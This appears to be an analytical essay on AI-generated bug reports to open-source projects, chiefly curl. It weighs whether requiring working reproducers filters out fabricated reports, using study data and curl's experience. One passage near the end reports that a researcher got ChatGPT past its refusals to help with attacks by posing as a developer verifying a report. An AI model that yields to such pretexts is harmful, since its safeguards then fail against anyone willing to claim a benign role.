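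The formula treats all false reports alike, although a reproducer stops some kinds much better than others. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 reports are fabricated, which is within the range Stenberg estimated for curl, and that running their reproducers exposes 95% of them. Suppose the other 450 false reports describe real behavior that isn't a vulnerability, and pass as easily as genuine ones. The team then has 40 genuine reports, 25 fabricated ones and 360 others. The rule has removed nearly all the fabricated reports, but the confirmed rate has risen only from 5% to 9%. A low confirmed rate under a proof requirement is therefore weak evidence that fabricated reports are getting through.

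Elastic, which makes search and security software, receives many reports of behaviour that is real but intended. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that triages the company's HackerOne reports, which numbered over 1,390 in the first half of 2026. The system rejects roughly 70% of reports by checking them against the company's rules, before it tries to reproduce anything. For example, several Elastic features send web requests to other servers by design. A reporter can easily demonstrate this, and repeating the demonstration would only confirm that the request goes out.

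People may also change what they send once they know about a rule. Someone who can't provide a reproducer may not submit a report, which would raise the share of genuine reports before the team reads any. The rule may also deter some genuine researchers, and the project's figures would not show this.

### What 120,918 bug reports show about reproducers

The best data on reproducers come from *Copilot or Culprit?*, a study by Liu and colleagues of 120,918 bug reports made to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They began with the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of eight programming languages and excluded those with very few or very many issues. They picked 100 at random from the remaining 376 and added the Linux kernel.

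A language model, GLM 5.3, labelled the reports. It recorded whether AI had found the bug or only helped a person report it, what the reporter had used AI for, and whether the maintainers had accepted the bug as real. A second model labelled the whole set again, and three reviewers settled the disagreements by reading the original discussions. If both models made the same mistake, it could have gone uncorrected.

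The researchers found signs of AI in 3,000 reports, or 2.5%. In 2,508 of these, AI had helped with a bug that a person had run into. AI had discovered the bug in another 396, and in the remaining 96 the maintainers only suspected that AI was involved. The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

Liu and colleagues then looked for features associated with a "valid" verdict in the 68,773 reports that had a clear decision from maintainers. Their statistical model adjusted for the project, the quarter, how the bug was discovered, how complete the report was and the role of AI.

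| What the reporter used AI for | Valid, among decided reports | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and testing | 81.2% | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 |
| Diagnosing the problem | 65.9% | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 |
| Suggesting a fix | 64.6% | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 |
| Writing the report | 63.9% | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 |
| Looking up information | 56.8% | 0.93 | 0.72 to 1.20 |
| Help with debugging | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.39 to 1.12 |

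An odds ratio of 1 means no association. A ratio of 2.25 would raise a 50% chance of being valid to 69%, with a confidence interval of 54% to 81%. Only the first two rows remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Using AI to write the report had almost no association with validity.

This is an association, and it may not hold when proof is required. People who ask a tool to reproduce a bug may be more careful than others. Some will also have dropped a report after finding that the reproducer didn't work, and the study would not include those reports. A proof requirement is meant to impose that habit on people who don't already have it, and they may respond by attaching a script they haven't run.

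Maintainers were more suspicious of reproducers made by AI, rejecting 23.53% of them compared with 5.14% of others. There were only 34 AI-made reproducers, of which maintainers rejected eight, used 13 and asked for more information about the other 13. With so few, the true gap could be much smaller or larger, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

AI-made reproducers did better than AI-made explanations. Maintainers rejected 59% of AI-made technical claims, such as statements about a bug's cause or its effect on security. They also rejected 55% of other technical claims, so explanations of bugs are often wrong even when AI didn't write them.

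The higher rejection rate for AI-made reproducers is consistent with the odds ratio of 2.25, because a faulty reproducer can accompany a real bug. Maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes even in reports they accepted as valid. A project that closes every report whose first reproducer fails will therefore miss some real bugs.

Some valid reports need no reproducer. Bugs that people or AI found by reading source code were valid in 79% of decided cases, compared with 45% for problems that people met in ordinary use. In March 2026, for example, a reporter who admitted to not being an expert on RISC-V, a type of processor, used Claude to find a mistake in the RISC-V code of the encryption library OpenSSL. The code should have stopped if either of two inputs was missing, but it stopped only if both were. A maintainer confirmed the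 mistake, explained that it came from copying similar code, and promised a fix and a test.

Maintainers accepted 37 (69.81%) of the 53 fuzzing bugs that Liu and colleagues had checked and reported themselves. The maintainers rejected two and had not clearly decided on the other 14. Among the decided reports, 94.87% were valid.

The paper compares the 69.81% with 25.51% for AI-discovered bugs in the main dataset. Much of that gap comes from reports without a verdict, which made up 62% of the AI-discovered group. Among decided reports, the rate is 95%, compared with 68% for AI-discovered bugs and 73% for all bugs found by fuzzing. That difference is still sizeable, but the researchers had expertise and time that most reporters lack, and no comparison group skipped the checks. The result shows what careful people can achieve with AI, but not how well a rule requiring the checks would work for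 other reporters.

The main dataset also differs from a bounty programme's inbox. It consists of public bug reports, mostly about problems people encountered while using the software, and reporters usually had no reward to gain from inventing a problem. A report counted as involving AI only if the discussion contained evidence of it, so the comparison group probably includes reports with undeclared AI use.

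### Curl's confirmed rate after 2025

Stenberg announced in April 2026 that fabricated reports were no longer a problem at curl, and that was still true in October. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he writes that the change began when curl returned to HackerOne in March. The confirmed rate was back at 15 or 16%, and more of the remaining reports, as a share, described real bugs than before.

| Period | Bounty | Platform | Number of reports | Confirmed rate |
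|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About two a week in the first half | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Well down from January | Unclear |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The end of the bounty may explain the drop in junk reports, but the evidence from February is mixed. In Martin's account, most of the junk stopped when the bounty ended. On 4 February, days after the bounty closed, Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending it "may not make much difference", as Brockmeier reported. By 12 February submissions had fallen, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* noted that AI slop had already turned up in the new GitHub inbox. Later that month Stenberg still couldn't separate the effect of losing the reward from that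 of moving the inbox.

Ending bounty payments probably doesn't explain the spring figures by itself. In 2025, curl confirmed fewer than five of every 100 reports it received. In spring, after payments ended, it received about 200 reports in the time it had taken to receive 100 in 2025, and confirmed roughly 30, about six times as many. If ending the bounty had only driven away people with false reports, curl would have received about 33 reports in that time, and the same five genuine ones would have made up 15% of them. In April, Stenberg expected to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 87 during nearly seven years of the bounty.

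The platform is an even less likely cause, because the quality improved after curl had gone back to HackerOne. HackerOne's countermeasures came too late to explain the change in March. Its new code of conduct dates from April at the earliest, and the company began requiring bounty hunters to verify their identity only between July and September, as Lee recounts.

Stenberg credited better tools. When someone asked what curl had done to improve its reports, he replied under the username bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had ended its rewards weeks earlier, so "nothing" is an exaggeration, but the timing supports his point about the tooling. HackerOne's surge of AI-assisted reports also began in February, when, according to Lee, developers released more advanced models and tools.

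Better tools can explain why curl received more genuine reports, but they probably don't fully explain why the fabricated ones disappeared. Programmes that still paid kept receiving poor reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. Curl's reports improved that same month. In October, Google was still complaining about invalid automated submissions. Ending curl's bounty may therefore also have helped.

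Curl's recovery does not show whether requiring proof filters out fabricated reports, because curl did not introduce such a requirement. HackerOne's rules call for a proof of concept, but curl was also using HackerOne in 2025, when the share of its reports that were confirmed was at its lowest.

The reports did come with better evidence. Stenberg wrote in October that AI tools often supplied good reproducers, and that this once complicated part of a reporter's work had become "just a prompt or two". If so, a proof requirement would now turn away fewer genuine reports than in 2025, which means s in the formula has risen. The change in f is less clear. The same tools make it easier to write a script that looks right, but a script can't crash an unmodified release of curl unless something in curl is wrong.

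### The same shift at the Linux kernel

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, described a similar change at almost the same time. In an interview that The Register published on 26 March 2026, quoted in Willison (2026), he said that some months earlier the kernel's developers had been getting AI-generated reports that were obviously wrong. They had found these "kind of funny", and the reports had not worried them much. Then "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". The new reports also came from people using AI, but they were good and described real problems.

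Kroah-Hartman gave no figures, so we can't tell from his account how large the change was. He placed it about a month before the interview, in late February, shortly before curl's reports improved. The kernel's guidance on AI-assisted reports can't have caused the change, because it came only in May. The demand for a reproducer is older, but if it was already in force when the bad reports arrived, it didn't stop people from sending them.

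Stenberg also asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects saw the same trend. People from 27 projects said they did, including Django, which demands a working reproducer, and Python, which does not. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and people who hadn't noticed a change may not have answered. But a shift that appears within a few weeks in projects with such different policies probably has a common cause outside the projects, and better models are the most plausible one. Any programme that tightened its rules in spring 2026 would have seen some improvement anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the rules' effect.

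### Programmes that did demand proof

Neither GitHub nor Google appears to have published the share of valid reports before and after its new rule. GitHub announced in May that it would demand a working proof of concept, and promised good researchers faster responses as the noise in the queue fell. The Hacker News described the queue as still growing in July, when GitHub cut its public rewards. But two months is a short trial, and some of the reports in that queue may have arrived before the rule.

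CSO Online reported that Google demanded stronger proof only for some reward tiers. People could therefore still send reports without it, and Google's team still had to open them. Such a requirement limits what a company pays for, but it reduces the number of reports to read only if it discourages people from sending them. Even a fairly good filter can leave mostly false reports. The one in the first example above stops nine false reports in ten, yet 70% of the reports that get through are false. Google's complaint in October that most automated submissions were invalid therefore doesn't by itself show that its demand failed.

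Martin concludes from the cutbacks at GitHub and Google that requiring proof gets rid of fabricated reports but not the growing number of real ones. The claim about real reports fits what happened at curl, where accurate reports became the main burden. The claim about fabricated reports is plausible, but the cutbacks don't demonstrate it, since both companies still complained about poor reports after asking for proof.

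The rising number of submissions makes the effect of the rules harder to judge. According to Lee, HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 22% more than in the second quarter. If a rule stops half of all reports while the number sent doubles, the queue stays the same length and the rule seems to have had no effect.

Lee also says that HackerOne's ratio of good reports to noise was improving by November. Its demand for a proof of concept may be partly responsible, but HackerOne had also introduced identity checks, hired more triagers and begun using AI agents to close clear-cut reports. These agents now process close to half of all reports. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each measure contributed.

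Other programmes also combine measures. Ethereum, a blockchain network, demands a fully functional proof of concept and makes people destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency before they can submit, with no refund even for valid reports. On the form that sets out these conditions, Ethereum still warns that a large increase in reports has slowed its replies to several days. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists further rules from platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency software. For example, Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn a reward, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if a report is spam.

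Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model of such rules. They treat proof requirements, deposits and caps as a single cost of taking part, and assume that the number of reports depends on how hard skilled researchers search. The model doesn't represent fabricated reports separately, so it can't be used to estimate the missing pass rates.

Before language models were a concern, HackerOne set a minimum ratio of valid to invalid reports for each person and limited how many reports a person could send in a given time. Laszka (2016) cites HackerOne's statement that the two measures together had reduced the share of invalid reports to around 25%. Neither measure required a reproducer, but convincing false reports were also rarer then. Laszka also warned that strict policies reduce the number of valid reports.

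Better records would make it possible to measure the effect of a proof requirement. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists the numbers of submitted reports and accepted findings among the minimum figures to publish about AI-assisted vulnerability research. Those two numbers give the confirmed rate, but not s or f. To estimate s and f, a programme would also have to take a random sample of the reports its rule rejects, investigate them as fully as the others, and count how many were real.

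## What a working reproducer does not settle

A team that ran every reproducer it received would know which reports describe real behaviour, but it would still have to decide whether that behaviour is a vulnerability, how serious it is and whether someone has already reported it. At curl, these decisions now usually take longer than fixing the code.

### Real faults that don't count as vulnerabilities

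curl's disclosure policy lists nearly twenty kinds of problem that the team does not treat as vulnerabilities. A reporter could demonstrate most of them with a working reproducer. The table gives five.

| What the reproducer shows | Why curl does not call it a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| A malicious server crashes curl through a null pointer | The server could do as much harm by stalling, and applications should be able to cope with a crash |
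| A program misuses libcurl's functions and crashes | curl promises security only for uses that its documentation allows |
| curl leaks a little memory now and then | Long-running programs already have to deal with growing memory use |
| An experimental feature fails | The feature is off unless someone chooses to build curl with it |
| A victim runs a curl command that an attacker wrote | The attacker could have had the victim run something far worse, such as a command that deletes every file |

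A large memory leak can still count because an attacker might use it to exhaust a machine's memory, and a small one might count if it exposes sensitive data.

Suppose a server sends a malformed reply that makes curl try to read from a null pointer, which holds the address zero and points to nothing. The operating system stops the program at once. The reporter supplies a script for the server, the crash happens every time on the latest unmodified release, and AddressSanitizer gives the line of code where it occurs. The report would pass any requirement for a reproducer. But the attacker has only interrupted a transfer that the server could have held up anyway by not replying, so curl's maintainers would probably fix the crash as an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability.

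Misuse of the library can look even more alarming. A program that uses libcurl creates a "handle" for each transfer and releases it afterwards, and the documentation forbids using a handle once it has been released. If a reporter's test program does so, AddressSanitizer will report a use of released memory inside a libcurl function. Some of curl's real vulnerabilities produce the same kind of error, so the maintainer has to know what the documentation allows to tell a vulnerability from misuse.

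Other cases are harder to judge. In March 2022, a reporter found that a server could close an MQTT connection halfway through a message and leave libcurl trying to read from it in a loop. This kept the processor busy, and by default nothing stopped it. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, Stenberg accepted that the bug was real and that a malicious server could easily trigger it. He decided not to call it a vulnerability because a server can also make a transfer last forever by sending nothing. Only applications that already allowed endless transfers were in serious trouble. The reporter disagreed and had a point, since a stalled transfer uses hardly any processor time. Curl's current policy excludes busy loops that eventually end, so a similar report could still cause an argument.

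### When a true bug gets no CVE

Another reporter took a disagreement of this kind to MITRE, as Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026). A website proves its identity with a certificate, which can cover a group of names, such as everything ending in ".example.com". Curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for ".example.com" itself, with nothing before the dot. DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, does not allow that name, so an attack would normally need someone to have added it to the victim's computer.

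Curl fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests for it, but refused to assign a CVE. The team calls such problems "lower than LOW". MITRE contacted curl about the case in February, May and June 2026, and on 24 June MITRE agreed that the bug was not a vulnerability. Nobody in the dispute denied that the bug had existed.

Stenberg argues for being strict because each CVE creates work for other people. Libcurl is so widely installed that security teams around the world have to check and update their software. That is a good reason not to announce harmless bugs, but a project that decides which of its own bugs are vulnerabilities also has an interest in keeping the number down. Curl publishes its discussions, and reporters can appeal, so outsiders have some way to check its decisions.

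### Three similar memory faults

Severity also depends on facts that a crash does not reveal, as three of the vulnerabilities that curl published in 2026 show. In each, curl's HTTP/2 code used memory it had already released.

The first was the stream-dependency fault, which requires a program to use one of two extremely rare options, according to curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026). The second, described in curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), has five conditions. The application must turn on server push (which lets a server send data unasked), share connections between transfers, and use HTTPS over HTTP/2. The server must then push something, and the application must accept it. Curl rated neither fault High. But the security company Averlon's database entry, *CVE-2026-18924*, lists the second as Critical and scores it 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, a widely used severity scale. The curl project does not use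 CVSS because it thinks the scale often gives misleading results.

Curl did rate the third fault High. Anthropic's Luna Tong found it with the company's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and reported it on 15 September. When curl uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could cut the transfer short, put its own data where curl expected one of its handles, and make curl run code. Tong's report included a complete Docker image, a packaged environment for repeating the attack.

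The curl team confirmed the report within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks, but the working attack did not settle how severe the bug was. The attack required an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a memory layout that suited the attacker, and that layout differs between Linux distributions and applications. Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) that the team did not rate the bug Critical because most attempts would probably just crash curl.

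AI models also tend to overrate the severity of their findings. By the time of a 2026 update on Anthropic's Mythos model, the company and outside security firms had checked 1,752 findings provisionally rated high or critical. More than 90% were real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* reported that the review had confirmed just over 1,000 as high or critical. The two articles may not count the same findings, but reviewers seem to have lowered the severity of several hundred real ones.

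### Forty-five findings from OSS-Scanner

The clearest test of what reproducers leave undecided came in November 2026, after curl maintainer Max Dymond signed the project up for OSS-Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November an automatic email announced 45 security vulnerabilities in curl, of which the scanner rated one Medium and 44 Low. Each had a report and a reproducer, and many had a proposed fix. The scanner listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

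Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated Low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong finding reported correct behaviour in curl as a vulnerability, and the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described. Stenberg does not say what the finding's reproducer did, but even a perfect one could only have shown how curl behaved, and someone would still have had to know which behaviour was correct.

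About 43% of curl's other vulnerability reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, roughly half the share among the scanner's reports. In the bounty's first six years, the figure was 20% (104 of 520 reports), according to a count Stenberg posted as bagder.

The 11% confirmed rate is partly due to the curl team's stricter standard for a Low vulnerability. A year earlier, the team might have accepted some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities. The stricter standard changes how findings are classified, but not how many pointed to a real problem, which was 41 of 45, or 91%. For curl's other reports in 2026, adding the 43% to the 15 or 16% that the team was confirming in spring gives a little under 60%. So the scanner found real faults more reliably than curl's other reporters did, but was worse at judging which ones mattered.

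Stenberg attributes the pattern partly to libcurl's many options, which let a tool keep trying combinations until one does something unexpected, even if nobody would ever use that combination. Other faults occur every time, so a developer would notice them in the first test. People usually report a bug because it got in their way, whereas many of the scanner's bugs had never affected anyone.

On 6 May, someone with access to the AI model Mythos ran it on curl's code and sent the curl team a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team accepted one as a vulnerability (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Three others were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug.

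The full text, *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (bagder, 2026), sets a strict standard for listing a finding. The model had to trace the dangerous data to its source, look for earlier checks that would stop it and confirm that a normal build contained the code. At least two of the five findings also had working reproducers. One showed that curl could accept a security setting for proxies and then ignore it. The other showed that a transfer could succeed with a key the server didn't accept, because curl reused the connection from an earlier transfer that had logged in to the same server with a different key. Since the team confirmed only one of the five findings, it must have rejected at least one that the model had reproduced.

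In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in a collaboration with OpenAI. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the curl project treated one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. That is a lower rate of vulnerabilities than OSS-Scanner's, but the comparison is rough because the engineer may not have presented all 22 as vulnerabilities.

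### Duplicates and long assessments

A reproducer also doesn't show whether a finding is new. Many people now run similar AI tools on the same code and find the same faults. Stenberg has noticed duplicates so similar in detail that people could hardly have written them independently. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, he warns researchers that a team may already have seen their finding seven times.

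A working reproducer does not show whether two reports describe the same bug, because different reproducers can trigger one bug and separate bugs can cause similar crashes. If the team has already fixed the first report, it can run the second reproducer on the repaired version to see whether it still fails. Until then, someone has to trace both reports back to the code.

A reproducer saves the maintainers from having to write one, and they can turn it into a permanent test once they have a fix. They still have to do the rest of the work Stenberg describes in *The pressure*, which includes judging how much the problem matters, writing a patch, finding out when the bug entered the code, drafting an advisory and discussing all of this with the reporter and the security team.

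In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg said that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A team can drop a fabricated report as soon as it finds that the function it describes doesn't exist. If the function exists and the crash is real, the team has to understand the fault well enough to say what an attacker could do with it.

Long reports add to the time maintainers spend on each bug. Stenberg found the OSS-Scanner reports far too long, even when the problem was simple. Some of the proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. By 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still unresolved.

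Even the team can change its mind about whether a bug is a vulnerability. On a Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was just a bug, according to *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. The team had confirmed only one of the seven reports it received the previous week, according to *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Several of the others turned out to describe unclear documentation.

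By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. If an average report took four hours, near the low end of Stenberg's range, seven a week would take 28 hours. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on the reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The 24 June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, and had fewer new features than the team had wanted.

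The cost of producing findings has fallen much faster than the cost of judging them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer review them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000. Contrast sells security tools, and the half hour is an assumption, but even at six minutes each the review would have cost $25,600.

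### Whether proof can reduce the load

Martin argues that demanding proof removes false claims without solving the problem of volume. HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, according to Rice's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. The valid share had stayed at about a quarter, so the number of valid findings rose to about 11,700, from about 6,700 a year earlier. A perfect filter would have removed some 35,000 invalid reports, but organisations would still have had about 5,000 more valid findings to deal with than in the previous March.

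The teams that fix vulnerabilities don't seem to have kept up. Aggarwal and Singh, in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, report that the number of vulnerabilities HackerOne's customers fixed each month fell by about 46% in the year to March. The backlog of confirmed but unfixed vulnerabilities grew more than 21-fold, and the backlog of critical ones grew about 25-fold. The average time to fix a vulnerability fell by about 80%, but that probably makes the teams look faster than they were, because the average leaves out everything still waiting. A team that quickly fixes the easy problems and ignores the rest will have a low average.

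Rice, who is also at HackerOne, writes that customers fixed about 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier, which contradicts the 46% fall unless the two articles count different things. Neither explains the difference. Aggarwal and Singh don't say how they measured the backlog. If they counted only vulnerabilities reported during those twelve months, the total would have grown twelvefold even if the same number went unfixed each month. HackerOne also sells a service for validating reports, so it benefits if customers worry about their backlogs. Still, both articles report that findings grew faster than fixes.

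Martin thinks organisations fixed less because they had too many reports. Aggarwal and Singh suspect the organisations were putting less effort into fixing. If Aggarwal and Singh are right, better filtering could help a little by freeing people who now check false reports, but only if their employers let them spend that time on repairs.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) shows a similar gap. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 (12%), though many may have been too recent for a fix. Outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of the company's findings and judged 94% of them valid. But Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone had already reported it or the project considers it outside the threats it defends against. By a similar measure, 91% of the OSS-Scanner findings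 at curl would count as valid, although the curl team confirmed only 11% as vulnerabilities.

The reply to Martin is that true reports are worth having even when they are a burden. Stenberg makes this point himself in *The pressure*, where he says that every real problem someone reports leads to a fix that makes curl better. AI tools prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before May 2026, and probably a dozen or more of those fixed vulnerabilities. Attackers can use the same tools, so a project that doesn't look for its flaws leaves others to find them first.

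That is a strong reply for a flaw like the one Tong reported, which came from the same scanner as the 36 ordinary bugs. It is weaker for a bug that no user will encounter, because time spent on it is taken from other work on the software. Stenberg was glad of the 45 findings, but he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings continued to be so trivial.

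## What the demands cost legitimate reporters

Requiring proof moves work from maintainers to reporters. Some need only a few extra minutes to provide it, but others have found a real flaw that they can't demonstrate. Caps, reputation thresholds and the end of rewards also affect reporters whose findings are accurate.

### Producing the proof

Demonstrating a flaw takes work beyond finding it. Someone who notices a missing check while reading code may still have to build the software, write a server that misbehaves in the right way and get the program into the state where the check matters. Triggering Satiro's SOCKS5 flaw, for example, took a web server, a distant proxy and a cap on the download speed.

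Companies sometimes ask for proof in a form that adds work but no information. In March 2025, the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann sent Microsoft a clear description of a bug with screenshots. Microsoft's security team replied that it could not proceed without a video. Dormann objected that a video would only show him typing the commands already visible in the screenshots (Jones, 2025), then made one that met the request while mocking it. Microsoft's reporting instructions list screenshots as acceptable proof, along with code samples, crash reports and videos. HackerOne, by contrast, closes reports that rely solely on a video, so a researcher may have to prepare different evidence for different companies.

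### Flaws that are hard to demonstrate

A race condition is a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order. If one appears once in 10,000 runs, a maintainer who runs the reproducer 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. The odds may also differ on the maintainer's computer. A reporter can make the fault more frequent by adding a delay to the code, but then the demonstration no longer uses an unmodified release.

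Other flaws exist only on systems the reporter doesn't have. Curl has run on over 100 operating systems and almost 30 processor architectures, and people can build it with many combinations of optional libraries. The reporter who found the mistake in OpenSSL's RISC-V code pointed to the faulty condition in the source, which was enough for the maintainer to confirm it.

Cryptographic weaknesses often leave a program working normally. Rogers's *Hacking with AI SASTs* gives an example from sudo, a program that lets users run commands as an administrator. When sudo checked a server's certificate, it accepted one for the wrong name if that name led to the same internet address as the right one. Nothing crashes, so a reporter has to set up a second name and certificate to demonstrate the problem. A slightly predictable random number generator is even harder to demonstrate, because the weakness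 may show up only in statistics on many outputs.

### The Joshua Rogers findings

In autumn 2025, curl fixed dozens of bugs that it would have missed under a strict proof requirement. Joshua Rogers, a security engineer, had been looking for an AI tool to help with code reviews at work, and tested several on open-source projects, including curl. The best was ZeroPath, which analyses source code without building or running it. Rogers told it to work out what the programmer had intended and report any code that did something else, even if it posed no security risk.

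His first report to curl, in mid-September, described a memory fault in its support for FTP with Kerberos, a login system. The fault was real, but an attacker could not reach it because the same code contained an endless loop and had not worked since 2024. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) attributes the lack of a CVE to "sheer luck". The team removed the whole feature. If curl had required proof of a crash in an unmodified release, it would have had to reject the report, because nobody could have produced that crash.

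At first, Rogers checked the scanner's findings himself and sent fixes with them. He told Bressers (2025), who hosts the Open Source Security podcast, that this became unmanageable after about 15 reports. Stenberg asked where all the reports were coming from. When Rogers explained, Stenberg asked for all the results and offered to triage them, since he knew the code much better than Rogers did.

The first list had more than 200 potential problems. Stenberg soon announced that he had made 22 fixes and had over twice as many issues left to go through. He described them as "mostly smaller bugs, but still bugs", with perhaps one or two security flaws among them. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, counted 49 completed code changes that credited Rogers's data. By 10 October the team had merged about 50 fixes from the first list, roughly a quarter of its entries.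 The rest were false positives and minor issues that the maintainers disagreed with or didn't think worth changing.

Rogers then sent a second list of 47 issues and a third of 158. By the time of Rogers's *Retrospective*, about 150 bugs had been fixed, and about 20% of ZeroPath's findings had been false positives, according to Stenberg.

The lists probably contained few or no reproducers. They were the raw output of a tool that doesn't run the code, and the four findings Stenberg quotes from recent AI-assisted reports give a location and an explanation but no script. Rogers had ChatGPT write proofs of concept for some issues. He reported others without being able to trigger them, reasoning that an engineer can see that code is wrong and needs fixing whether or not anyone can exploit it.

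A reproducer would have added little to one of the quoted findings, a memory leak that had been in curl for over a decade. During a Kerberos login, curl received a token from the server and stopped if the token was not four bytes long. The code that freed the token's memory was about eight lines further down, so stopping early leaked that memory. A maintainer can confirm this by reading those few lines, but a reproducer needs a malicious server that takes part in a Kerberos login.

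Another finding was a comment that wrongly described an argument to one of curl's internal functions as optional. The team corrected the comment, though there was no faulty behaviour for a user to reproduce.

If curl had demanded a reproducer for every entry, Rogers would have needed about 400. At half an hour each, they would have taken around 200 hours of unpaid work, mostly on small bugs, and he would probably have sent only a few entries. A rule for vulnerability reports alone would not have applied to most of the lists, because they contained mainly ordinary bugs and Stenberg had asked for them. But the Kerberos report came in as a vulnerability report from someone the team didn't know. If curl had closed it for lack of a crash, Stenberg might never have asked for the rest.

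The case doesn't show that every project should welcome raw scanner output. Stenberg works on curl full time, and he and Stefan Eissing worked hard to get through the first list in a couple of days. A few years earlier, Rogers had sent the developers of Squid, a web proxy, about 50 issues he had found by hand and by fuzzing. The developers were grateful but didn't have the time or money to fix the issues, and working through them with Rogers took two and a half years. Rogers had also earned some trust at curl by checking his first findings and writing fixes. He was working at the security company Aisle by the time curl credited him with finding and helping to fix a confirmed vulnerability.

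### When a reproducer takes "a prompt or two"

Making a reproducer has become much easier since Rogers sent his lists, as Stenberg's phrase "just a prompt or two" suggests. Rogers had already found ChatGPT good at making them in 2025, although it sometimes refused to help with an attack. He got around this by saying he was a developer who had received the report and wanted to check it.

A maintainer can still confirm that something really failed by running a reproducer. A working reproducer also used to suggest that the reporter had spent time on the problem and understood it. It no longer does, because a person can now get a script that triggers a crash without knowing what causes the crash or whether it matters. Requiring proof therefore does less to limit the number of reports than it would have in 2025, although it still exposes fabricated ones.

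The demand for proof is now a small burden for many reporters, but it remains a larger one for people who can't use a strong model or afford to run it enough times. In 2025, Rogers put the price of a good scanner at about $200 a month for 25 code repositories. That is cheap for a company, but a student might not pay it to report flaws to a project that no longer offers rewards.

A model also can't supply a rare processor or trigger a race condition on demand. People who report flaws that depend on these may even be worse off than before. When reproducers were hard to make, maintainers often saw genuine reports without one. If nearly every genuine report has one, a report without it looks more suspicious, and the few genuine exceptions will tend to describe the flaws that are hardest to reproduce. The Linux kernel's advice to question a report when the AI tool can't produce a reproducer is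 sensible for most findings but could mislead a maintainer about these hard-to-reproduce flaws.

### Money, delays and exploits

Curl's bounty paid an average of at least $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability. At that rate, the nearly 50 vulnerabilities Stenberg expected in 2026 would have earned their finders about $57,000. Curl's decision to end the bounty doesn't explain all of that loss, because the outside fund that financed the rewards also stopped taking submissions. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told The Stack that programmes can reduce AI-generated reports without ending rewards, but the site noted that open-source projects may find this harder because of their open principles and limited resources.

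Apple's cap on open reports delayed a serious finding. One flaw that the start-up Bynario found was in the part of macOS that lets people view and control a Mac from another computer, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). Someone who had logged in with a viewer's password could read protected files and then run commands with full control of the machine. The article puts the black-market value of such an exploit at up to $200,000. The attack did not corrupt memory, so a tool such as AddressSanitizer would not have detected it.

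TechSpot says Apple's system blocked five reports that Bynario tried to send, but MacRumors and IT之家's *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026) say five went through before the block. Bynario could have asked for a higher limit, but it would have had to wait for Apple to answer.

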